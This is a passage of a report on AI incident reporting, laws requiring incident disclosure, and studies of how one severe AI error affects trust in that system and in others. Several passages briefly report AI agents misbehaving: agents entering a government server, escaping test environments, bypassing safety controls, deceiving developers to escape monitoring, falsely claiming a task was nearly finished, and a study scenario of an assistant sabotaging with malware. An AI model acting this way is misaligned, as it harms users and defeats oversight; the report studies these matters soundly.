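When exposure is unknown, the apparent trend in incidents can depend on which proxy researchers choose. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents, using the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub as a proxy for exposure. From February to September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 such incidents a month, the most in any period they examined. Relative to the programs' popularity, the rate had returned to near its long-run average. GitHub users can mark a program as a favourite without running it, so neither figure is enough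 to determine whether deepfakes became more dangerous.

News headlines rarely mention such uncertainty. In early 2026, a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### What organisations do afterwards

Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract the responses described in 9,705 entries from the three registers. They found at least one response in about 6,900 entries and sorted these into categories.

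| Reported response | Share of entries with a classified response, by register |
|---|---|
| Someone investigated the incident | 30% to 43% |
| Courts, police or regulators acted, or someone sued | 34% to 45% |
| Someone restricted or withdrew the system | 20% to 25% |
| The organisation denied responsibility or avoided acting | 3% to 4% |

The low figure for denial is probably misleading. The press seldom reports that a company stayed silent, but it usually reports a lawsuit. Popchanovska and colleagues also used only one article per entry, normally the first one linked. Early articles often appear before a company has decided what to do, so the study may miss many later repairs and withdrawals. A reported response also doesn't show that anyone carried it out or that it worked.

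The percentages also exclude entries with no response. In the OECD's data, 30% of the classified entries mention an investigation, compared with 19% of all 7,027 entries.

Companies explain very little about incidents in public. Richards and colleagues looked at 163 reports that AIID editors had tagged as responses, attached to 48 incidents. About 97% did not meet the AIID's own definition of a response, which requires an official public statement from whoever developed or deployed the system. Many recorded the reactions of parents, politicians or other outsiders. The few official statements promised to learn from the incident but didn't explain what the company had learnt, so they offered engineers elsewhere almost nothing that would help them avoid the same mistake.

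### Reporting duties in law

Legal reporting duties could fill some of these gaps, because a company must report a qualifying event even if no journalist has noticed it. Such duties are new for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists only China, the European Union, California and South Korea as having adopted them for general-purpose systems as of November 2025.

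The EU's AI Act creates two duties to report incidents. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 should therefore produce few reports, if any, before those dates.

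In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the computing power used to train them. New York's similar RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021 and revised the rules in June 2025.

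| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the EU's voluntary code of practice | No duty to publish the reports |
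| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident, defined in the same way | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No duty to publish the reports |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
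| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident, in terms close to California's | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | An annual report by a new state office |
| NHTSA crash order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles and driver assistance | A crash with a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days; monthly for lesser crashes of self-driving vehicles | Data on each crash, with some details withheld |
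| California vehicle testing rules | Companies testing self-driving cars | A collision | 10 days | Collision reports and annual mileage |

The laws set very different thresholds. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's parameters, and the second is loss of control over a model. Both count only if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

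If the dosing chatbot killed one child, SB 53 would probably not require a report, because nobody had lost control of the model and the risk fell far short of 50 deaths. The EU's definition would cover the death if the chatbot had led to it directly or indirectly. But the developer would first have to learn of the death, and transcripts seldom show what happened to the child. These laws also don't require a doctor who treats an overdose to tell the developer.

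Little of the information will reach the public. A summary without names can show that incidents are becoming more common, but it would not help a hospital choose between two chatbots. Only the crash rules produce public records of individual incidents, and among those rules only California's also provide the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

Most of what outsiders know about failures inside AI companies comes from what the companies choose to publish. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that it had intercepted a large cyberattack carried out with its coding assistant. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

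Publishing these cases helps other developers check their own agents for the same behaviour, but it probably loses the company some goodwill. SB 53 would not require developers to report most such events unless somebody was hurt. Even the Medicare portal breach, in which an agent got into a government server, would probably fall below its reporting threshold.

However, calculating a failure rate from the 19 cases would require the number of tasks the agents carried out. The cluster in May and June might reflect a worse model, or the company might have examined those months more closely. A rival that published no cases might have safer agents or might not have looked for failures. If customers and regulators hold published cases against a company, they reward the rival whether or not its agents are safer.

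### Designing a reporting system for general-purpose AI

Wei and Heim's paper, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, sets out seven choices that anyone designing an incident reporting scheme has to make, rather than proposing a single scheme. It also looks at how nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, have made those choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
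| Goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone accountable for it |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outside experts or governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the risk has developed | A hazard, a situation that exposes someone to it, a near miss or actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
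| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action |

The goal of a reporting scheme constrains most of its other design choices. An engineer will hesitate to describe a mistake to an agency that can fine the company for it, so a scheme meant for learning usually needs confidentiality and a recipient without the power to punish, while one meant for accountability needs named companies and penalties. Wei and Heim found few schemes that pursue both goals, and suggest that governments may need several schemes.

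They also favour collecting near misses, because these are much more common than incidents that cause serious harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. For severe incidents, they suggest that companies file a short notice soon after discovery and add the results of their investigation later. The evidence may be spread across several people or organisations. In the United States, for example, farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison centres each report pesticide poisonings through their own channels. In the dosing example, the developer has the transcript, the parent knows how much medicine the child swallowed, and the hospital knows how badly the child was hurt.

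### Mandatory and confidential reporting

Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report certain accidents to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and other staff can also describe mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since the 1970s. NASA removes the reporter's identity, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports, including information about hazards that was not available elsewhere.

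Copying this arrangement does not guarantee the same result. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

AI companies may be no more willing than the railways to take part in voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim note that they compete intensely, are reluctant to share technical details and have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. Confidentiality would also be harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands of people could have written a pilot's account of a near miss. Only a handful of companies could report an agent escaping its test environment, so experts might guess which one it was.

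There is some evidence that mandatory reporting works. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general, which found that the laws cut identity theft complaints by about 10%. When the laws exempted encrypted data, companies did not report thefts even if the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this gap saw data breach complaints fall by about 13%. Mandates therefore need careful drafting. They can also backfire, because a company that expects its reports to be used in court may write less down.

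The case for mandatory reporting of AI incidents is strongest when someone has died or been seriously hurt. Injured people have an interest in learning the truth, which a confidential system does not serve, and companies have the most reason to keep these events quiet. A mandate would be harder to enforce for near misses, because nobody outside the company may learn of them. Employees are also more likely to report them if they are protected from retaliation. Governments could require reports of deaths and serious injuries and offer a confidential channel for everything else, run by a body that cannot issue fines.

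Neither channel would produce a failure rate on its own. Two million reports from pilots show what can go wrong in an aircraft, but the number of reports depends on how willing pilots are to write them. Regulators could solve part of the problem by requiring developers to report how much their systems are used along with their incidents, as California's rules do for self-driving cars. A chatbot company, for example, would report how many conversations about medicines it handled that year and the serious injuries it knew of. The injury count would still be too low, but a regulator could at least tell whether it was growing faster than use.

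## What one severe error does to trust in the system that made it

Suppose a parent gets 100 correct answers from the dosing chatbot and then catches it recommending ten times the right dose. Many parents would stop using it for medicines, even though it has been right 99% of the time. Whether that is an overreaction depends on what the parent knew about the failure rate beforehand.

### When one failure is strong evidence

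Suppose the parent starts out 99% sure that the chatbot is a good one, which gives a dangerous dose once in a million answers, rather than a bad one, which does so once in a thousand. A hundred correct answers only raise the odds that it is good from 99 to 1 to about 109 to 1, because even the bad chatbot would get through them without a failure 90% of the time. But a dangerous answer is 1,000 times as likely to come from the bad chatbot, so after seeing one, the parent should be about 90% sure that the chatbot is bad. The parent would then need about 6,800 correct answers in a row to become 99% sure again that it is good.

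Someone who already knows the chatbot's failure rate should barely change their mind about it after one more failure. For example, an engineer who has tested it on hundreds of millions of questions and found one dangerous answer per million already expects failures.

The severity of an error also affects how much trust is lost. A dose that is 5% too high could be a rounding error, but a parent who sees a tenfold dose learns that the product has no reliable check for absurd doses, so other absurd answers may get through. The parent also learns how much harm the next failure could do, and can reasonably demand a much lower failure rate before relying on the chatbot again.

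People can also generalise too far from a failure. According to the model of learning in *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024), failing an easy task should damage someone's reputation more than failing a hard one. This makes sense when judging people, since a student who cannot add will not manage calculus. AI systems, however, sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. A parent who stops asking the chatbot about drug interactions after the overdose is probably being sensible, but is probably generalising too far if they also stop using it to correct spelling.

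Some people expect too much of machines from the start. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research in which people believed algorithms performed almost perfectly, then quickly lost trust after an error, whatever its severity. Someone who believed a machine was perfect was mistaken, but would be right to change their mind after one error.

### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than a person. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total.

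In the first experiment, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used each student's application to predict how well the student had later done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw how 15 forecasts had turned out, either the model's, their own or both, while a control group saw none. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual percentile. Later experiments changed the bonus, used a different task (ranking American states by airline passengers) or replaced the participant's own forecasts with another person's.

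The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. In all four experiments that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. People who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better. Seeing a person's larger errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person.

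The beliefs participants reported in the first experiment help separate bias from reasonable learning. The actual figures in the table come from the average bonus each set of forecasts would have earned.

| Share of forecasts within 5 percentiles | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated by people who had seen no results | 47% | 37% |
| Estimated by people who had seen both sets of results | 37% | 32% |
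| Actual | about 18% | about 14% |

Participants had overrated the model, so those who lost confidence in it came to a more accurate view of it. Most people who had seen the model's results then made the mistake of betting on the human forecaster, even though those who had also seen the human's results still thought, on average, that the model was right more often.

Participants in the later experiments said that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. That may justify forgiving a person's error, but it was a poor reason to bet on a person in these experiments, because nobody got feedback during the ten paid forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that people might be less averse to algorithms if they believed models could learn. Developers now correct chatbots between versions, but a user who reports an error may never find out whether it led to a correction.

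Later work found limits to the effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), the same researchers found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. The double standard also does not always appear when the human adviser is an expert, because an obvious mistake can reduce trust in the expert about as much as in the machine. Researchers also now use the term "algorithm aversion" more loosely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports rates of 45.1% among the American public and 44.4% among West Point cadets, but it counted any rejection of correct advice, whether or not the person had seen the system fail.

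The 2015 experiments also provide little evidence about rare, severe failures. The admissions model's predictions were off by 23 percentiles on average, so participants saw a mediocre model make repeated ordinary errors. Researchers need a system that is otherwise right to find out what a single serious error does to trust.

### One error in 14 images

In an experiment reported in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people recruited online each review 14 images that an AI system had supposedly classified. Half the groups played a military operator looking for threats, and the other half played a social media moderator protecting teenagers from harmful content. After each image, participants learned the correct classification.

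The classifier made one error or none. Every error was a false alarm, with something harmless flagged as dangerous. An earlier panel of 117 people had judged which false alarms were severe. The error came on the first image, on the last or at a random point. Two settings, two levels of severity and four timings (including no error) made 16 groups of about 23 people. At the end, participants rated their trust in the classifier on a five-point scale.

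Mean trust was lower in the severe-error groups (3.03) than in the mild-error groups (3.27). The averages for each combination of severity and timing, across both settings, are more informative.

| When the error came | Severe-error groups | Mild-error groups |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random point | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No error | 3.40 | 3.26 |

A mild error made almost no difference to trust. This conflicts with the claim that any error, even a mild one, damages trust, at least for people who, like these participants, had heard in advance that the AI might not be perfect. A severe error on the last image lowered trust by about 0.5 to 0.7 points, depending on the comparison group. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

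The severe-error average of 3.03 includes people who were assigned to a severe-error group but never saw an error. Without the no-error groups, the averages are about 2.92 for severe errors and 3.27 for mild ones, so the published gap of 0.24 understates the effect of severity. But the two no-error groups differ by 0.14, so gaps of that size could be due to chance or the choice of images.

The paper also misstates the size of one effect. Partial eta squared measures how much of the variation in trust a factor explains, after setting aside the variation that other factors explain. Freel and colleagues report F(1, 348) = 4.28 for severity, which gives

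4.28 ÷ (4.28 + 348) = 0.012,

or about 1%, instead of the 0.04 they print. The same calculation gives about 0.056 for timing and 0.036 for the combination of severity and timing. Severity on its own therefore had a small average effect, partly because the average includes people who saw no error.

All the significant differences between pairs of groups were in the military setting. There, trust after a severe error on the last image was 0.74 to 0.91 points lower than in the groups with a mild error or no error. In the social media setting, the corresponding difference from the no-error group was 0.55 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With 23 people per group, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance, and the combined effect of severity and timing did not differ significantly between the two settings. The results therefore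 don't show that people forgive severe errors on social media.

The evidence on timing is also weaker than the lowest average suggests. Even in the military setting, the researchers do not report a significant difference between a severe error on the last image and one on the first. When they left out the no-error groups, the effects of severity and timing each remained just significant, but their interaction did not (p = 0.08). They also cite robot experiments by Rossi and colleagues in which severe errors damaged trust more when they came at the start.

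If late errors do reduce trust more than early ones, some of the difference is probably bias. Thirteen correct answers and one wrong one are the same evidence in any order, as long as the system stays the same. But if a developer keeps updating the system, the latest answer is better evidence of how it works now, so users are right to give it more weight. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit the effect by saving the most reliable outputs for last, though they did not test this.

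### Why people keep using systems that have failed

Participants in that experiment rated their trust but never had to decide whether to use the classifier again. A serious failure often has a smaller effect in studies of what people do. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

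*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance by how much 577 participants bid to use an AI tool that would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Before bidding, they watched the tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors.

| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Average bid | Expected winnings at the same success rate |
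|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Expected winnings fell by 20 cents and bids by only 6, which suggests that people reacted too little to the extra errors. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so. None of the errors was severe. Errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did, but they did not reduce bids significantly more. People's stated expectations of a system can therefore change without a matching change in what they will pay to use it.

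An error also cannot reduce trust if nobody notices it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with an AI adviser. When participants did not learn the right answers, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Participants adjusted their reliance only when they received explicit feedback. A parent whose child recovers from a moderate overdose may blame the vomiting on the fever and keep trusting the chatbot.

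Other users notice the error and keep using the system. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people about chatbots inventing facts. Of those asked, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a minor fall and 31% a significant one. Some kept using ChatGPT, but more cautiously. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes a woman whose chatbot repeatedly assured her that a task was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before she was due to meet investors. She still felt that AI had greatly increased what she could achieve. Another participant said their trust couldn't be broken because they had never had any.

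It can be rational to trust a system less after a severe error and still keep using it. Suppose an AI system saves a translator 20 minutes on each of 300 documents a year, or 100 hours in total, but makes one bad error a year that takes 10 hours to fix. The translator can trust the system less after the first such error and still save 90 hours a year by using it. Spending five minutes checking each document would take 25 hours a year, so even if checking caught every bad error, it would save time only if an error took more than 25 hours to fix. If one error could end the translator's career, the translator should check every document, but might still use the system. Researchers who recorded only whether the translator kept using the system would miss the change in checking.

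Experience may also make failures seem less alarming. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) had 73 experienced users of AI agents rate descriptions of ways an agent can fail. Those who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe on a five-point scale, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate to an agent again, than those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it.

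This may be partly because they had learned to deal with the failure, for example by giving clearer instructions or checking the agent's work. But the study recruited frequent users, so anyone who had given up on agents after a severe failure was unlikely to take part. The failures people had experienced may also have been milder than those others imagined. Users were least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed a safety or security control, a failure that only 5 of the 17 people who rated it had experienced. Users also expected the most severe kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice, so a user's good experience with an agent may include serious failures the user never noticed.

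### What repairs trust

Most research on repairing trust concerns robots that apologise, explain, deny responsibility or promise to do better. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews this work and lists an apology with an explanation among the most effective responses. Detailed explanations worked better than a general admission that something had gone wrong.

Promises are riskier. In one experiment covered by the review, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its first failure. This should worry the developer of a widely used chatbot. If the chatbot gives a million answers a day and still fails once in a million on average, a promise that the error will never happen again has a 63% chance of being broken within a day. The parent who received the promise probably won't see the next failure, but may read about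 it.

Findings about blame are harder to reconcile. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should recover from failures, cites experiments in which apologies that accepted blame worked better than denials, and denials were sometimes worse than doing nothing. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment in which the most effective explanation blamed external factors. The experiments compared different responses, so both findings may be right. But a company that chose its explanation for its effect on trust rather than its accuracy would mislead users about the risk.

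Apologies and explanations also have a limited effect on lost trust. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a study by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three failures. It also reports a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, covering 69 studies and 7,769 people, in which a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust. The meta-analysis covered trust in general, so it is only indirect evidence that good performance can rebuild trust after a failure.

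The image experiment offers a more direct hint that trust can recover. People who saw a severe error on the first image then saw 13 correct classifications, and their trust averaged 2.98, compared with 2.72 for people who saw the error last. If the difference is due to recovery, people regained a little over a third of the trust lost, relative to the group that averaged 3.40. Some participants who were unimpressed at first said they changed their minds as the correct answers accumulated. In the military setting, however, people tended to remain wary after a severe early error.

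Evidence on chatbots is more limited. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred apologies that explained the error to routine or empathetic ones, but disagreed about which apology was best for invented facts. The study had no comparison group without an apology, so these preferences don't show whether any apology repaired trust.

Nobody has shown that these methods of repairing trust work after severe harm. Freel and colleagues cite work by Correia and colleagues in which a robot's explanations were largely ineffective when its error had serious consequences. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists severity among the factors that might explain the field's mixed results. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust Recovery* (2026) outlines an experiment to test whether a joking apology works better after mild errors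 than after severe ones. Even the severe errors in such experiments usually injure nobody, so the results may not apply to people who have suffered serious harm, such as a parent whose child is in hospital.

The earlier calculation suggests why an apology alone should not be enough to restore the parent's trust. The parent is now 90% sure that the chatbot is a bad one, and a company can apologise just as easily for a bad chatbot as for a good one. An explanation is more useful if the parent or an independent tester can check it. If the developer replaces generated doses with a fixed table that a pharmacist has approved, the parent can see that the cause of the error is gone without waiting for 6,800 correct answers. If the company regained the parent's trust without fixing the fault, the next wrong dose would be more dangerous, because the parent would be less likely to check the label.

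## How one system's failure lowers trust in others

A parent who catches the dosing chatbot recommending ten times the right dose may stop asking a rival company's chatbot about medicines, even though the rival's chatbot has never given them a wrong answer. This is trust spillover, a change in attitudes to one AI system caused by the failure of another. Avoiding the rival's chatbot protects the child if both chatbots run on the same faulty model, but if the rival's is safer, the parent gives up a useful product.

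A common explanation is what psychologists call out-group homogeneity, the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. If people see AI systems as an out-group, they may generalize from one system's failure to all of them, while attributing a human clerk's mistake only to that clerk.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested this explanation in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In a separate check, they asked 300 people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they belonged to the same group as various algorithms and human officials. The average was 1.86 for the algorithms and 5.34 for the officials. People can be expected not to count themselves among algorithms, so it matters more whether they also think that algorithms resemble one another.

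### Failures of government algorithms

Participants in the main studies read about a failure by a government algorithm or the same failure by a human official. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another official, was to make similar errors elsewhere. One study adapted a news story about a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Participants then judged an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky.

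The table gives average ratings, where 7 means that errors are likely.

| Subject of the failure | Participants | Another algorithm | Another person | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 recruited online | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security payments | 300 matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud checks on benefit claims | 202 with a technology background | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
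| Unemployment benefits | 502 recruited online | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Support for poor families | 201 parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints | 200 recruited online | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. When d is 0.35, there is about a 60% chance that a random person who read about the algorithm would give a higher rating than a random person who read about the official, compared with 50% if there were no effect. When d is 0.65, the chance is about 68%. Longoni and colleagues call this tendency to generalise more widely from algorithms' failures "algorithmic transference".

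The main studies had no comparison group that read about no failure. Participants who already thought algorithms were worse than officials at calculating benefits would therefore give the same answers without generalising from the failure they read about. To address this, researchers in several studies told all participants that 35% to 40% of such calculations are inaccurate on average. The gap remained, but participants could still have believed that algorithms made more than their share of the errors.

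### Perceived similarity

In the study of unemployment benefits, participants also rated how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing such work were to one another. Ratings averaged 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. In a statistical model, this perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 points of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors. The gap did not vary with scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge, which fits the result for people with a technology background.

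This does not prove that perceived similarity caused the generalisation. Participants rated similarity after predicting the second algorithm's errors, so some may have described algorithms as alike to justify having predicted that it would fail.

A further experiment with 403 people provides better evidence because it varied how similar the algorithms seemed. Half the participants read that different states use different contractors, so the algorithms (or people) have very little in common. This lowered the average rating for another algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, while the rating for another person hardly changed (4.39 and 4.45). The paper's text describes the change for algorithms as a rise, but the average fell.

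Stressing the differences shrank the effect from 0.89 points to 0.19. Longoni and colleagues conclude that it eliminated the effect, but the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so a gap as large as the one in the Arkansas study could have remained. The researchers also told participants outright that it would be hard to put these algorithms in one group, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

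Human supervision had a similar effect. In a study with 304 people, the average rating was 5.39 for another algorithm, 4.60 for another person, and 4.30 for an algorithm that helped a person who made the final decision. The researchers suggest that people do not see an algorithm and a human working together as an out-group. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch mistakes. Either way, participants were responding to a description of supervision, and supervision may not work in practice. For example, police officers who compared photos by eye after a face-recognition match still arrested the wrong people.

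How people describe a failure may also affect who shares the blame. In another study, participants read that an algorithm, a person or a company had miscalculated benefits. They rated another algorithm 5.14, another person 4.46 and another company 4.21. Most assumed that people had made the company's decisions. A news report that blames "an AI" for a wrong dose might therefore lower trust in rival chatbots more than one that blames the company that sold it, though the study didn't cover chatbots.

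### Willingness to apply for public services

People who need unemployment benefits usually cannot choose whether an official or an algorithm calculates them, only whether to apply, so distrust could cost them money. In three studies, Longoni and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to apply if their own state used an algorithm, or a person, to calculate benefits. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely).

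| Service | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 | 0.27 |
| Support for poor families | 3.97 | 2.93 | 0.55 |
| Consumer protection | 4.36 | 3.56 | 0.52 |

Participants were less willing to apply after reading about an algorithm's failure, but their average answer for disability benefits was still on the willing side of the midpoint. Spillover also seems to explain only part of the difference. In the researchers' analysis, expecting the second algorithm to make errors accounted for between 24% and 30% of the difference in each study. Much of the rest may come from a dislike of having an algorithm decide one's claim, which participants could have felt before reading about any failure.

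The same problem affects the study that asked about trust directly. Its 200 participants read about a failure in a Pennsylvania county police department's efforts to prevent child abuse, then rated their trust in Rhode Island's police. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 when the Rhode Island police used an algorithm and 4.02 when they used a person. This effect (d = 1.13) is larger than the effects on willingness to apply, but expected errors again accounted for only about a quarter of it. Many people would probably object to a police algorithm that monitors families even if they had never heard of one failing.

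### From one assistant to AIs in general

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included the comparison that the benefits studies lacked. Participants read about an office assistant, which was either a chatbot or a human. For some participants, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to blame the damage for its late work. For others, it downloaded ordinary software by the normal procedure. Participants then judged the assistant and the group it belonged to.

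The researchers call the result moral spillover, meaning that a judgment about one individual's morality carries over to others. The table shows, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely participants thought each group was to act immorally.

| Study and group | After the ordinary act | After the harmful act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (720 people): chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Study 1: human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
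| Study 2 (684 people): AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Study 2: humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first study, one bad assistant damaged the reputation of its whole group, whether chatbots or people. The effect was somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the second study, a harmful act changed opinions of AIs in general but not of humans in general, and this difference was significant.

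Manoli and colleagues changed three things between the studies. They gave the assistant a name, Ezal, asked about all AIs or all humans instead of assistants, and had everyone rate both groups. Any of these changes could have stopped people from generalising about humans. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are, but they did not measure perceived similarity.

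Differences in experience could also explain this pattern. Adults have met thousands of people, so reading about one more dishonest colleague should hardly change their view of humanity. They know much less about AIs, so a single case should change their view of AIs more, even if they think AIs are just as varied as humans.

Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, participants rated AIs as less likely to act immorally (3.61) than humans (above 4 in both conditions). The paper's title refers to a double standard, and its summary says that people judged AIs more harshly, which is true of the change in ratings but not of their level.

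These ratings also don't measure trust directly. Participants judged whether members of the group would do things such as break the law after an authority told them not to, or put themselves at risk to save someone, and whether they deserve moral concern. A parent can think a chatbot is well behaved and still refuse to let it choose a dose, because trust in this case depends mainly on competence. The researchers suggest that moral spillover could reduce trust, but they did not test whether participants became less willing to rely on another AI system. Their scenario also involved deliberate harm, whereas most of the failures in this report are mistakes.

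### The belief that AI cannot learn

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In four experiments in different contexts, people generalised more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors. Participants in earlier research on algorithm aversion held a similar belief about the statistical model they had seen fail.

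This belief about learning easily explains why people would expect the same system to fail again, but it is a weaker explanation for why they would expect a different system to fail, since a rival chatbot may never have had the fault. People would also have to assume that the rival is likely to have similar faults and that neither system would correct them. The belief may therefore add to perceived similarity as an explanation rather than replace it.

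Longoni and colleagues tested the related idea that people blame a person's error on passing circumstances but an algorithm's error on something permanent inside it. Participants attributed the algorithm's failure more to internal causes, but this did not explain why they expected another algorithm to fail. The researchers did not ask whether algorithms could learn, so their result does not contradict Dai and colleagues.

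The two explanations suggest different ways for a company to reassure customers after a rival's failure. If perceived similarity is the main cause, the company should explain how its system differs from the one that failed. If the main cause is the belief that AI cannot learn, the company should show how it finds and corrects errors. Researchers could compare the two messages by giving each participant one, the other, both or neither. The evidence for perceived similarity is currently stronger, because Longoni and colleagues varied it and found that expectations changed too.

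In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) designed an experiment to test whether watching one algorithm perform badly lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together, and so makes them avoid unrelated algorithms.

### Short scenarios and immediate answers

Nearly all the evidence on spillover from these experiments comes from people recruited online who read a few paragraphs and answered immediately. No participant lost or applied for benefits, or had to decide whether to use a second system. Stated opinions can change more than behaviour does, so the effect on actual use may be smaller than the measured effect, though it could be larger for someone whose own child was harmed.

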